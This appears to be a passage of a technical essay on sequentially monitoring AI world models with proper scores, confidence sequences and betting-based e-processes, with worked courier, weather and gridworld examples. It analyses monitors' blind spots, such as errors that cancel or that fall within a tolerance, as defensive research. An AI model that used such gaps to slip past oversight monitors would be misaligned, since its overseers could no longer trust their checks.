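A forecaster who can randomise doesn't need even a stable success rate to be calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that randomising can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the weather. A forecaster who doesn't randomise cannot stay calibrated against an adversary like Belot's, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. Choosing randomly between 0.49 and 0.51 works against this adversary because it hides which side of one half the forecast will fall on. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that, over T forecasts, the calibration error of such methods beyond a small tolerance shrinks in general no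 faster than in proportion to 1/√T.

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also describe a simple correction for a miscalibrated forecaster: replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. Dawid showed that this kind of recalibration is incoherent. It still guarantees that the corrected forecasts have a long-run Brier score no higher than the original refinement score, whatever the weather does. The correction would change the courier's 0.9 to 0.8. But it cannot add resolution, so the courier still would not discover that failures come in runs, and a monitor that measured only calibration would detect no error.

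### The alignment monitor

Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that uses proper scores for systems whose states are fully observable. After each step, the monitor scores the model's prediction of the new state using the Brier or spherical score. For more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The monitor updates the average score and reports an interval around it.

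The interval estimates the average expected score over all the steps so far. A prediction's expected score is the average score it would receive if its next state could be drawn repeatedly from the true distribution. Nobody can observe this score directly, because each step happens only once.

The alignment monitor uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain their true values at once with a stated probability, such as 95%, however long the run. Its user can therefore check the interval after every outcome and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unsuitable for this because its guarantee applies to a single sample size fixed in advance, and recalculating it after every outcome creates many chances to be misled. Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 forecasts and found that the probability that ordinary intervals had missed the true value at least once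 rose well above 5% and kept rising.

The monitor only has to store the number of outcomes t, the average score, and N, the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. After many outcomes, the interval extends about 1.46 × √(N × g)/t to each side, where g depends on the permitted error probability and grows extremely slowly with N. Since N grows roughly in proportion to t, halving the width takes about four times as many outcomes. The guarantee requires a bounded score and assumes that the true distribution of each outcome is set before the model predicts it. It still holds if the environment changes over time.

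This generality makes detection slower. If the courier's owner applied the formula to its Brier scores with a 5% error probability, it would typically take roughly 500 jobs for the interval to exclude 0.09, the expected score under the model. By then the courier would have lost about 200. The earlier count of failures in 100 jobs gives strong evidence much sooner, but it allows the owner to check the results only once and relies on the exact distribution that the model implies.

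The differential version of the monitor tracks the difference between the scores of the model and a reference model, and reaches a verdict once the interval excludes zero. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program that checks the properties of probabilistic systems. They made two kinds of wrong model for each chain, and ran each comparison five times for up to 1,000 steps. For the first kind, they replaced the transition probabilities with their reciprocals and rescaled them, so that likely transitions became unlikely. With the true chain as the reference, the monitor found these models worse after an average of 29 to 52 observations, depending on the chain. For the second kind, they added a little random noise to every transition probability. The monitor needed 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains, and reached no verdict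 within 1,000 steps on the other three.

A more realistic reference model assigned equal probability to every possible successor of a state. With this reference, the monitor detected the reversed probabilities after 33 to 54 observations. But on four of the eight chains, it correctly rated the noisy model as better than the reference. That result could mislead a user into thinking the noisy model was right.

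The weighted version lets the user decide which predictions and outcomes matter. In one example, the user wants to know whether a bank approves loans at different rates for two groups. The model has the right approval rates but the wrong proportion of applicants from each group. The unweighted monitor detected this error, while the weighted one correctly ignored it. In another example, the model wrongly predicts that the system can never leave a set of safe states. A monitor that gave most weight to departures from this set detected the error sooner than the unweighted one. The weighted monitor's intervals narrowed more slowly in both examples. Henzinger and colleagues also have no general method for deriving the weights from the property the user wants to check.

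The basic monitor is fast enough for most agents. On a laptop chip, it took about 0.2 milliseconds per step with 10 possible states and 0.26 with a million. The time per step doesn't increase as the record grows, but the weighted version may have to store and reread the whole history.

### Better on average, or better at some point

The differential monitor relies on Choe and Ramdas's method for comparing two forecasters, which estimates the average difference between their expected scores. They applied it to 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Betting odds predicted the results slightly better than the website FiveThirtyEight. The 95% interval for the difference in average Brier score was about 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games. The odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.007 to 0.011. When outcomes are this unpredictable, even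 a useful improvement in a model changes the score very little.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test the stricter claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence against this claim, multiplying it by a factor above 1 when the other forecaster scores better and below 1 when that forecaster scores worse. The factors ensure that the measure cannot grow on average if the claim is true. This makes the measure an e-process, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis (here, the claim) is at most 1 no matter when the test stops.

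One version of the test checks the claim that the courier model's forecast of 0.9 is at least as good as a rival's constant forecast of 0.8. It multiplies the evidence by 4/3 after each failure and by 16/17 after each success. If the true success rate is 0.8, the evidence takes an average of roughly 340 jobs to reach 20, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. The test is slow partly because the claim holds for any success rate of 0.85 or more, so rejecting it takes more jobs than rejecting a rate of exactly 0.9.

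Choe and Ramdas object that rejecting the stricter claim can mislead. Suppose a rival is slightly better than the usual forecaster on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will eventually reject the claim that the usual forecaster is always at least as good, although nobody should switch to the rival. They found something similar when they reanalysed Henzi and Ziegel's rain forecasts for four European airports. In Frankfurt, they found strong evidence that one method had beaten another at some point between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average.

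The objection is sound if the aim is to choose a forecaster. For that purpose, Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, compare the scores of two methods sequentially until one has a sufficient lead, and they prove that the procedure stops in finite time with probability one. A monitor, however, is meant to detect that the model is wrong. Because the scores are proper, no rival can have a better expected score than a correct model at any step. Evidence that a rival was better on Sundays is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, even if the rival would be a poor replacement.

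Averages can also hide an error that appears late. Suppose the courier's success rate matches its model's forecast of 0.9 for the first 1,000 jobs and then drops to 0.8. Compared with a reference that always forecasts 0.8, the model scores better by an average of 0.01 per job before the change and worse by 0.01 per job after it. The model's average score over the whole record would stay better than the reference's until another 1,000 jobs had passed, by which time the courier would have lost about 400.

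## Testing the model after every outcome

A monitor should check the world model after every outcome, since every further job costs the courier money if the model is wrong. Ordinary statistical tests and confidence intervals don't allow for such repeated checks. Suppose the courier's owner calculates a p-value for the number of failures after each job and stops the courier once it is 5% or less. This rule stops the courier if two of the first three jobs fail, or three of the first eight, four of the first 14 or five of the first 20. Even if the model is correct, the rule stops the courier within 20 jobs in about 9% of runs.

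The probability of a false alarm keeps rising towards 1. By job 10,000, the first 100 jobs make up only 1% of the record, so the test has a nearly independent 5% chance of rejecting the correct model. It has another at job 1,000,000, and in an endless run it must eventually reject the model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why testers of AI systems can't stop whenever they like under traditional statistics.

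Scientists have long made the mistake of checking whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this back to William Feller, who noticed it in research on extrasensory perception in 1940. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing it. A monitor is designed to check after every outcome, so it needs a test that limits the probability of a false alarm across all its checks combined.

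### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It compares the model with one specific rival. After each outcome, the test calculates a likelihood ratio, the outcome's probability under the rival divided by its probability under the model, and multiplies it by the ratios from earlier outcomes. The test rejects the model if the product rises to an upper limit, accepts it if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues to the next outcome. The user chooses α, the probability of rejecting the model when it is correct, and β, the probability of accepting it when the rival is correct. The upper limit is then approximately (1 − β)/α, and the lower limit is approximately β/(1 − α).

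Suppose the owner tests the courier's 0.9 against a rival rate of 0.8, with α at 1% and β at 5%. The limits are 95 and about 0.05. Each failure doubles the product, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. The test needs roughly 80 jobs on average to accept the model if the true rate is 0.9, and roughly 95 to reject it if the true rate is 0.8. If the first 26 jobs all succeed, the test accepts the model after the 26th.

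Accepting the model makes sense for a factory inspector who has to release a batch of goods. But the courier keeps working after the test accepts its model, so the owner has no reason to stop watching. In the 1960s, Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins studied tests without a lower limit, which suit a monitor better because they either reject the model or continue indefinitely.

### Betting against the model

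Ramdas and colleagues describe these tests as gambling. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each outcome, buys a bet whose payoff depends on what happens. A payoff can't be negative, so the monitor never owes anything. Each bet is fair, meaning that its price equals its expected payoff under the model's probabilities. The monitor stakes all its money each time, so its wealth after several outcomes is the product of the payoffs per unit staked. If the model is correct, no strategy can be expected to make money, so if the monitor becomes rich, this is evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong.

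One fair bet against the courier's model pays 2 after a failure and 0.889 after a success. Its expected payoff under the model is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1. The two payoffs are also the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. Multiplying each payoff of a fair bet by the model's probability for that outcome gives numbers that add up to 1, so they form another probability distribution, in this case 0.2 for failure and 0.8 for success. Every fair bet is therefore a likelihood ratio between some rival and the model, even if its designer had no rival in mind.

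The jobs don't have to be similar. If the model gives a different probability for each one, the monitor places a different bet each time. The rival's forecast may depend on everything observed so far. Each bet only has to be fair given the history up to that point and placed before the outcome is known.

### Why the monitor can stop at any time

A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how often a correct model can lose badly. Suppose the monitor decides to stop betting as soon as its wealth reaches some level b. If the model is correct, each bet leaves the expected wealth unchanged, and so does not betting. After any number N of outcomes, the expected wealth is therefore still 1. In the runs where wealth has reached b, the monitor holds at least b, and in all other runs it holds at least zero. Hence

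1 ≥ b × (probability that wealth reaches b within N outcomes).

If the model is correct, the probability that wealth reaches b within N outcomes is at most 1/b. This holds for every N, so the probability that wealth ever reaches b is also at most 1/b, a result known as Ville's inequality. To keep the false-alarm probability at or below α, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a limit of 1%.

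The true false-alarm probability is usually lower than α. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference exactly. It arises because wealth often jumps past b instead of landing on it, some wealth remains in runs that have not reached b, and some is lost if the bets are worse than fair. In one of their examples, the model is a fair coin, the rival gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the monitor raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20, which guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. Over 150 flips, the false-alarm probability is 2.95%, and the monitor detects a coin that really has the rival's bias 64% of the time. A user who commits to ending the test after 150 flips can lower the threshold to about 13.2, which raises the detection probability to 71%.

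An agent's monitor seldom has such an end date. The test can still be improved somewhat if the distribution of the jumps is known. De la Peña and colleagues consider waiting times that follow an exponential distribution, with a rate of 1 under the model and 0.8 under the rival. A threshold of 16 then keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, and detection takes about 113 outcomes on average, instead of the 121 needed with a threshold of 20.

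### How long the courier takes

The growth rate of a bet is the average gain in the logarithm of wealth per outcome. If the courier's true success rate is 0.8, the bet on 0.8 has a growth rate of

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889 ≈ 0.0444.

This is the KL divergence from the true rate to the model's. At α = 0.01, the monitor must raise the logarithm of its wealth from 0 to ln 100, or about 4.61, so the alarm takes about 4.61/0.0444 ≈ 104 jobs. By then the courier has lost about 42. At α = 0.05 the alarm takes about 67 jobs, and every tenfold reduction in α adds about 52 jobs.

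The formula ln(1/α)/(growth rate) for the average detection time ignores the final jump past the threshold, which adds a few jobs. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* proves that, for likelihood-ratio bets under certain conditions, the formula's error grows no faster than the square root of ln(1/α). Individual runs vary far more. The courier's detection time has a standard deviation of about 75 jobs, so an alarm at job 40 or job 200 would not be surprising.

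At α = 0.05, the two monitors based on average scores needed roughly 500 and 340 jobs for the same courier. The bet was faster because it tests the exact probability of 0.9 and because it happened to use the true rate.

### Favourable bets that go broke

A monitor that chooses the bet with the highest average payoff will choose badly. The table shows four fair bets against the courier's model and what each earns if the true rate is 0.8.

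| Success rate the monitor bets on | Payoff after a success | Payoff after a failure | Average payoff | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.944 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.044 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 4 | 1.33 | −0.047 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | minus infinity |

The last bet stakes everything on failure and doubles the monitor's money on average. After ten jobs, its expected wealth is 1,024, but this comes entirely from the one run in about 10 million in which all ten jobs fail and wealth reaches 10 billion. In every other run the monitor has no money left to bet, so it can never raise an alarm afterwards. Its wealth reaches 100 only if the first two jobs both fail, so it detects the wrong model only 4% of the time. This makes the test nearly useless even though it is valid, with a false-alarm probability of 1%, the maximum under Ville's inequality.

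The bet on 0.6 never loses everything at once, and its average payoff is higher than that of the bet on 0.8. But payoffs multiply, so its losses after successes outweigh its gains after failures. Over 100 jobs with 20 failures, its wealth falls below 0.01.

John Kelly recommended in 1956 that gamblers maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Logarithms turn the product of payoffs into a sum, and the average of its terms converges over many bets. The best bet by this criterion is the likelihood ratio of the true distribution to the model's. Leo Breiman's 1961 work supports using the same bet in a monitor, because when outcomes are independent and identically distributed, it reaches a high threshold in the shortest expected time as α approaches zero.

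### When the monitor doesn't know the true rate

The owner usually doesn't know the true rate, and a bad guess can make the monitor miss a problem. A bet on 0.6, for example, would miss a true rate of 0.8. The bet on 0.8 makes money in the long run only if the true rate is below about 0.855. This happens to be close to the courier's break-even rate of 0.857, so the monitor will tend to raise an alarm when the courier is losing money.

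One solution is to divide the money among several bets at the start and let each account grow or shrink separately. The total is an average of fair bets, so Ville's inequality still applies. With two equal accounts, total wealth is at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone. For the bet on 0.8, losing half the money delays detection by at most about 16 jobs. This method of mixtures also works with infinitely many accounts, for example when the monitor spreads its money evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1.

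After 100 jobs with 80 successes, the bet on 0.8 has a wealth of about 85, and the uniform mixture has about 8.5. At a growth rate of 0.0444, making up this difference takes about 52 jobs. But the mixture can adapt to errors of any size. If the true rate were 0.5, the mixture would reach a wealth of 100 after about 11 jobs, compared with 16 for the bet on 0.8. A narrower mixture that covers only rates from 0.7 to 0.9 is a compromise and has about 42 after the same 100 jobs.

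The uniform mixture also detects errors that don't matter. At a true rate of 0.88, the courier makes a profit, but the mixture would raise an alarm after roughly 4,300 jobs. To avoid this, an owner has to test a model with a stated tolerance.

The monitor can instead estimate the rate from the outcomes so far and use the estimate as the rival for the next bet. Wald mentioned this plug-in method in 1947. If the estimate is simply the share of successes so far, a success on the first job makes it 1. The monitor then stakes everything on another success and loses all its wealth at the first failure. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. One smoothed estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r successes in n jobs, the rule that Dawid's forecaster used. It produces exactly the same wealth as the uniform mixture, 8.5 after the 100 jobs, but in general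 mixtures and plug-in bets give different results.

Both methods require the monitor to choose its strategy in advance. A person who tries many strategies on a finished record and reports only the one that won the most has no protection against false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking" and say that betting makes it easier to recognise but doesn't prevent it.

### When no single bet is fair

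So far the model has given one probability for each outcome, but the null hypothesis often contains many models. Suppose the courier treats its success rate as constant but unknown, and the owner wants to know whether any constant rate could be right. This amounts to testing whether the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of a sequence is as probable as the original.

A product of fair bets cannot test this claim, because the next bet would have to be fair, or worse than fair, for every possible success rate. If the rate may be arbitrarily close to 1, the payoff after a success can't exceed 1, and if it may be arbitrarily close to 0, the payoff after a failure can't exceed 1 either. The monitor's wealth can therefore never grow, whatever the courier's record.

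The monitor can solve this by playing a separate game against each possible rate, with the same rival in all of them, and reporting the lowest wealth. If the courier has some constant rate, one of the games is against that rate, and wealth in that game reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. The lowest wealth is never higher than the wealth in that game, so it has the same guarantee. Its expected value is also at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, which makes it an e-process. Ramdas and colleagues explain that every e-process stays at or below the wealth from such a family of games. The simplest e-process is the wealth from a series of fair bets against a single model.

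To calculate the lowest wealth, the monitor divides the rival's probability for the whole record by the highest probability that any constant rate gives it. Bayesians comparing hypotheses divide instead by the record's average probability over the possible rates, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* points out that this ratio has an expected value of at most 1 only if the true rate is drawn from the distribution used for averaging.

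Suppose the courier's jobs form the Markov chain described earlier, in which a job succeeds with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. A monitor that checks only calibration detects no error in a constant forecast of 0.8. If the rival uses the chain's probabilities, the natural logarithm of the e-process against all constant rates grows by about 0.106 per job in the long run, and the e-process reaches 100 after roughly 60 jobs.

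Vladimir Vovk found another way to test exchangeability, in which the monitor ignores part of the data. Suppose it records how late each delivery is but uses only the latest delay's rank among all the delays so far. If the delays are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank. The monitor can turn each rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value, by breaking ties at random and then picking a random point in that rank's equal share of the interval. Under exchangeability these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, so the monitor has a single distribution to bet against.

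de la Peña and colleagues examined a version of Vovk's method with three accounts. One bets on high numbers, another on low ones, and the third keeps its money. After each outcome, every account puts 1% of its money into a common pot, which the accounts share equally. This prevents an account from becoming too poor to exploit a later change. They simulated a million exchangeable sequences. Wealth had reached 20 in 2.5% of them after 200 outcomes and in 4.4% after 2,000, below the guaranteed 5%. The method has a price, since the decision to stop may depend only on the ranks and not on the delays themselves. In experiments with sequences of successes and failures, it was also less powerful than the e-process.

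### Betting against a full forecast distribution

Many world models predict a probability distribution for a quantity, such as a temperature or a travel time. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) convert each outcome to its probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the observed one. If a model gives a 70% probability to temperatures of at most 15 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 15, the PIT is 0.7. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This extends the condition on the medians of Dawid's forecaster to every other percentile.

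A fair bet on the PIT can follow any non-negative curve over the interval from 0 to 1 whose average height is 1. A rising curve makes money if outcomes are higher than predicted, and a U-shaped curve does if outcomes often fall in the tails of the forecasts, which means the forecasts are too narrow. Arnold and colleagues estimate the curve from earlier PIT values by fitting a beta distribution or using a more flexible smoothing method. To avoid ruin, they place no bets on the first ten outcomes and afterwards keep a small, shrinking share of the money out of each bet.

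In simulated records of 360 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether data follow a given distribution, was better than these bets at detecting forecasts that were too high or too low. The bets were better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow. They did this well only because they could signal an error at any point in the record. When only the wealth after the last forecast counted, they detected fewer errors than the standard tests.

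Arnold and colleagues then tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from the 50 simulations that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs for each prediction. Statistical models fitted to data from 2002 to 2008 corrected the forecasts for known errors. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, with the first year reserved for estimating the initial betting curve.

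In Mannheim, the two-day precipitation forecasts were too narrow throughout, and wealth rose steadily to 100,000. On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the one-day forecasts predicted, but only from January to June, so wealth grew only in those months each year. The statistical correction had used separate settings for April to September and October to March, which did not match this pattern.

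The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. The errors cancelled over the whole period, so the histogram of PIT values was nearly flat. The monitor's wealth had exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011, but it then lost almost all of it by continuing to bet on the old bias. Someone who saw only the final histogram and wealth would have concluded that the forecasts were fine. An alarm in 2011 would have been justified, because if the model were calibrated, the probability of the wealth ever reaching 10 million would be at most one in 10 million.

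Some forecast errors do not show up in the PIT values. Arnold and colleagues adapt an example in which each outcome follows a bell curve. The forecaster averages the correct curve with a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on a coin flip. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors in the two directions balance, so the PIT values are independent and uniform. A monitor that receives only these values cannot detect the errors, but one that also receives the result of each coin flip could bet against the shift.

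World models often predict many quantities at once. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, reduce each outcome to a summary before testing the forecast against it. For wind speeds across Europe, the summary might be the average over all locations or the variation between them. The test detects errors only in the feature the summary measures.

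### What an alarm means

Ville's inequality limits how often correct models cause alarms, but the share of alarms that are false also depends on how many models are correct. An alarm at α = 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that the model is 99% likely to be wrong. Suppose an owner has 1,000 couriers, one of which has a wrong model. The monitors of the other 999 may raise about ten false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a one in eleven chance of being right. Bayesian updating gives the same answer. If the only possible rates are 0.9 and 0.8, with initial odds of 999 to 1 in favour of 0.9, a wealth of 100 from the bet on 0.8 reduces the odds to about 10 to 1.

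The alarm also doesn't show that the rival is right. A monitor that bets on 0.8 will eventually build up large winnings if the true rate is 0.7, or if the courier succeeds on every dry day and fails on every wet one and it rains often enough. The owner knows that 0.9 is a poor description of the record, but still has to find a better one.

The absence of an alarm is even harder to interpret. Low wealth may mean that the model is correct, that the monitor has bet on the wrong kind of error, or that evidence is still accumulating. If the model was correct for a long time and then failed, the monitor may have lost so much wealth beforehand that it recovers slowly.

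Zhou and colleagues face the same difficulty when they audit AI systems. The auditor looks for a group of inputs on which a system performs below a required level, and may choose each new test case based on earlier results. Betting against the claim that no such group exists sometimes rejected that claim after only 20 observations. But if the auditor finds no failing group, the search may have been poor. They therefore run a second test, betting against the auditor's claim that the search will find one. Even if this test rejects the auditor's claim, it shows that the system is sound only if the search was good enough to find any failing group that existed.

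The courier's owner can also look for evidence that the courier is profitable, which requires the monitor to bet against every success rate up to the break-even point of 6/7. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 1.05 after a success and by 0.7 after a failure, which is fair at 6/7 and worse than fair at any lower rate. If the true rate is 0.9, as the courier's model predicts, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of only 0.008 per job. The stake would take about 560 jobs to reach 100, more than five times as long as it takes to detect a true rate of 0.8.

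## What the monitor should look at

A model learned from finite data is almost never exactly right, so a monitor that can detect errors of any size will eventually raise an alarm, even if the error is harmless. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) traces this problem to Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1938 that goodness-of-fit tests become too powerful when there are plenty of data. He argued that a test is useless if people already know what its result will be.

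The remedy is to test whether the model is close enough, an idea that *The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) credits to Hodges and Lehmann (1954). A robust model allows for this tolerance by predicting a range of probabilities. The monitor's designer must then work out how to bet against a whole set of distributions and which features of the record to bet on.

### The price of tolerance

A bet against a robust model is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution that the model admits. Suppose the owner only wants to know whether the courier is losing money, so they accept any success rate of 6/7 or more. One fair bet pays 0.933 after a success and 1.4 after a failure. Its expected payoff is exactly 1 at a rate of 6/7 and lower at every higher rate. If the true rate is 0.88, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the courier works.

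The tolerance also delays justified alarms. At a true rate of 0.8, this bet has a growth rate of 0.0121, so an alarm at α = 1% takes about 380 jobs. By then the courier has lost about 150. The table gives the delay for other limits, each with the best bet for a true rate of 0.8.

| Lowest success rate allowed | Growth rate | Jobs until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0444 | 104 |
| 0.88 | 0.0259 | 180 |
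| 6/7 (about 0.857) | 0.0121 | 380 |
| 0.82 | 0.0013 | 3,500 |

Errors just outside the tolerance take very long to detect, because log-wealth grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the error's distance beyond the tolerance. If the true event rate is unknown, the monitor also has to estimate it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, construct a monitor for models that allow the probability of every event to be off by up to a fixed amount. With two possible outcomes, they prove that having to estimate the rate lowers expected log-wealth by at most ln(n + 1) over n observations. After 380 jobs this bound is 5.9, more than the log-wealth of 4.6 needed to raise the alarm.

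Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, study the same trade-off for a fixed amount of data. One of their motivating examples is particle physics, where researchers compare collision data with simulations of the Standard Model that are slightly wrong. They find that when the tolerance is small enough, the smallest detectable error has the same order of magnitude as with no tolerance. Beyond that point, a wider tolerance can make errors harder to detect.

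A tolerance can also limit harm instead of distance from the model, as the courier's limit of 6/7 does. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) treats a change in the environment as benign if it lowers the model's expected loss or raises it by less than a stated margin. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies such a margin to the average loss since deployment.

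### Two ways to construct a fair bet

In the windy line world of Kurečka and colleagues, the robust model allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85, but the true values are 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left. When the agent tries to move right, a monitor could bet on whether the move will succeed.

The scale construction starts with payoffs in the desired proportion, for example 11 if the agent moves right and 4 if it slips left. Among the admissible probabilities of moving right, 0.85 gives the highest expected value, 0.85 × 11 + 0.15 × 4 = 9.95. Dividing both payoffs by 9.95 gives a fair bet that pays about 1.106 or 0.402. At the true probability of 0.95, the bet's growth rate is 0.0497.

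The reverse information projection starts with a guess at the true distribution. It finds the admissible distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the guess to it, and bets the likelihood ratio of the guess to that distribution. If the guess is 0.95, the closest admissible probability is 0.85, so the bet pays 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.118 after a move to the right and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.333 after a slip. Its growth rate is

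0.95 × ln 1.118 + 0.05 × ln 0.333 ≈ 0.0507.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, proved that a growth-optimal bet exists for any guess and any set of admissible distributions, and that the bet equals this likelihood ratio whenever the projection exists. Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës (2023), in *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics*, extended the projection to cases in which the divergence is infinite.

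The two constructions differ most when the guess lies within the tolerance. A guess of 0.8 is admissible, so the projection gives a payoff of 1 for both outcomes, which amounts to not betting. Wherever the model is right, this is the best response, because any other fair bet loses log-wealth on average. The scaled bet above would shrink the monitor's wealth by about 10% per step if the true probability were 0.8. The scale construction gives the neutral bet only if the desired payoffs are all equal.

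A series of fair bets was useless for testing whether the courier has a constant but unknown success rate, but the robust models that Kurečka and colleagues study avoid this problem. Each admissible set in these models is a polytope, the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every valid monitor of such a model, some series of fair bets raises the alarm at least as early on every record that is possible under the model. An unknown constant rate links all the jobs, whereas in a robust model the environment can use a different admissible distribution at every step.

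### Four monitors on a windy line

Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitors on a line of 13 cells, with α = 5% and an agent that chooses "left" 90% of the time. The wind almost exactly offsets this preference, so the agent moves left with probability 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 and keeps wandering over the whole line.

| Basis of the bets | Steps until the alarm, best fixed setting | Steps until the alarm, with learning |
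|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 130 | not needed |
| Coordinates of the cells | 175 | 350 |
| Scores | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | not reported | 2,100 |

The first monitor is only a reference, since it receives the true probabilities in advance. Its best bets have growth rates of 0.0212 when the agent tries to move left and 0.0507 when it tries to move right. The average, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, is 0.0242. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes ln 20/0.0242 ≈ 124 steps, plus a few more because the final jump overshoots it.

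No valid monitor can raise the alarm much sooner on average. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average alarm time for processes whose next state depends only on the current one. As α shrinks, the bound approaches ln(1/α) divided by the divergence from the true process to the nearest admissible model, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it. The tolerance accounts for most of the 130 steps, since the same calculation gives about 30 steps against a model that predicts exactly 0.75.

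The transition-wise monitor estimates the outcome probabilities separately for each action in each cell and uses them as its guess. Its bets approach the best possible ones, but it has to learn the effect of the same wind separately for 26 combinations of cell and action. In 2,100 steps, the reference monitor's bets would add about 51 to its log-wealth, while an alarm requires only 3. The transition-wise monitor therefore forgoes about 48 in log-wealth while it learns, or a little under 2 for each combination.

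The score-based monitor, adapted from the one by Henzinger and colleagues, bets only on how well each outcome agrees with the prediction. On this line, it can use only whether the agent made the intended move or slipped. Intended moves succeed with overall probability 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.59, not far below the admissible minimum of 0.65. The growth rate is at most 0.0077, so even the best bets of this kind need about 380 steps. Bets derived from the Brier score need 650 steps with the best fixed setting and 1,200 if the monitor has to learn the setting.

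Coordinates suit this error much better, because the wind adds 0.2 to the probability of the right-hand cell everywhere and for both actions, so the monitor can learn from every step. With its best setting it needs 175 steps instead of 130, because its formula only approximates the ideal bets. Learning the setting doubles the time to 350 steps, a loss of about 3 in log-wealth, compared with 48 for the transition-wise monitor.

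### Errors that cancel

If the agent chooses left and right equally often, its moves succeed with an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.75, exactly as the original model predicts. A monitor that bets only on whether moves succeed therefore can't gain evidence against the model, however long it runs. The reference monitor would need only about 83 steps to detect the error.

The tolerance widens this blind spot. If the agent chooses left at random in any fixed share of steps between 25% and 75%, the overall success rate stays between 0.65 and 0.85, and the score-based monitor gains nothing on average. The monitor would work when tested on an agent that mostly moves left, but it could become useless if the agent's behaviour changed, even if the wind and the model stayed the same.

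The model gives the intended move the same probability whether it is left or right, so any score based only on the predicted probabilities treats slips to the left and right alike. The monitor needs more information about the outcome, such as its direction.

### Sharing what the monitor learns

Kurečka and colleagues propose a design between the two extremes, which they call a mixture of linear monitors. The designer describes each possible next state by a short list of numbers, its features. In the gridworlds these can be the logarithm of the predicted probability and the state's coordinates. Each linear monitor has one parameter per feature, and the list of parameters is called θ. The monitor multiplies each feature by its parameter, adds the results and takes the exponential of the sum to get a positive weight for each possible next state. The scale construction or the projection then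 turns the weights into a fair bet. Because the same parameters apply in every state, experience in one cell improves the bets in all the others.

Because the best parameters are unknown, the design uses the method of mixtures. In the experiments, Kurečka and colleagues divided the initial wealth among 300 linear monitors, whose parameters they drew at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

For the idealised version, which covers every possible θ, Kurečka and colleagues bound the regret, the log-wealth that the mixture loses by not knowing the best parameters θ\* from the start. After T steps, it is at most

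|θ\*|²/(2σ²) + d × ln(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

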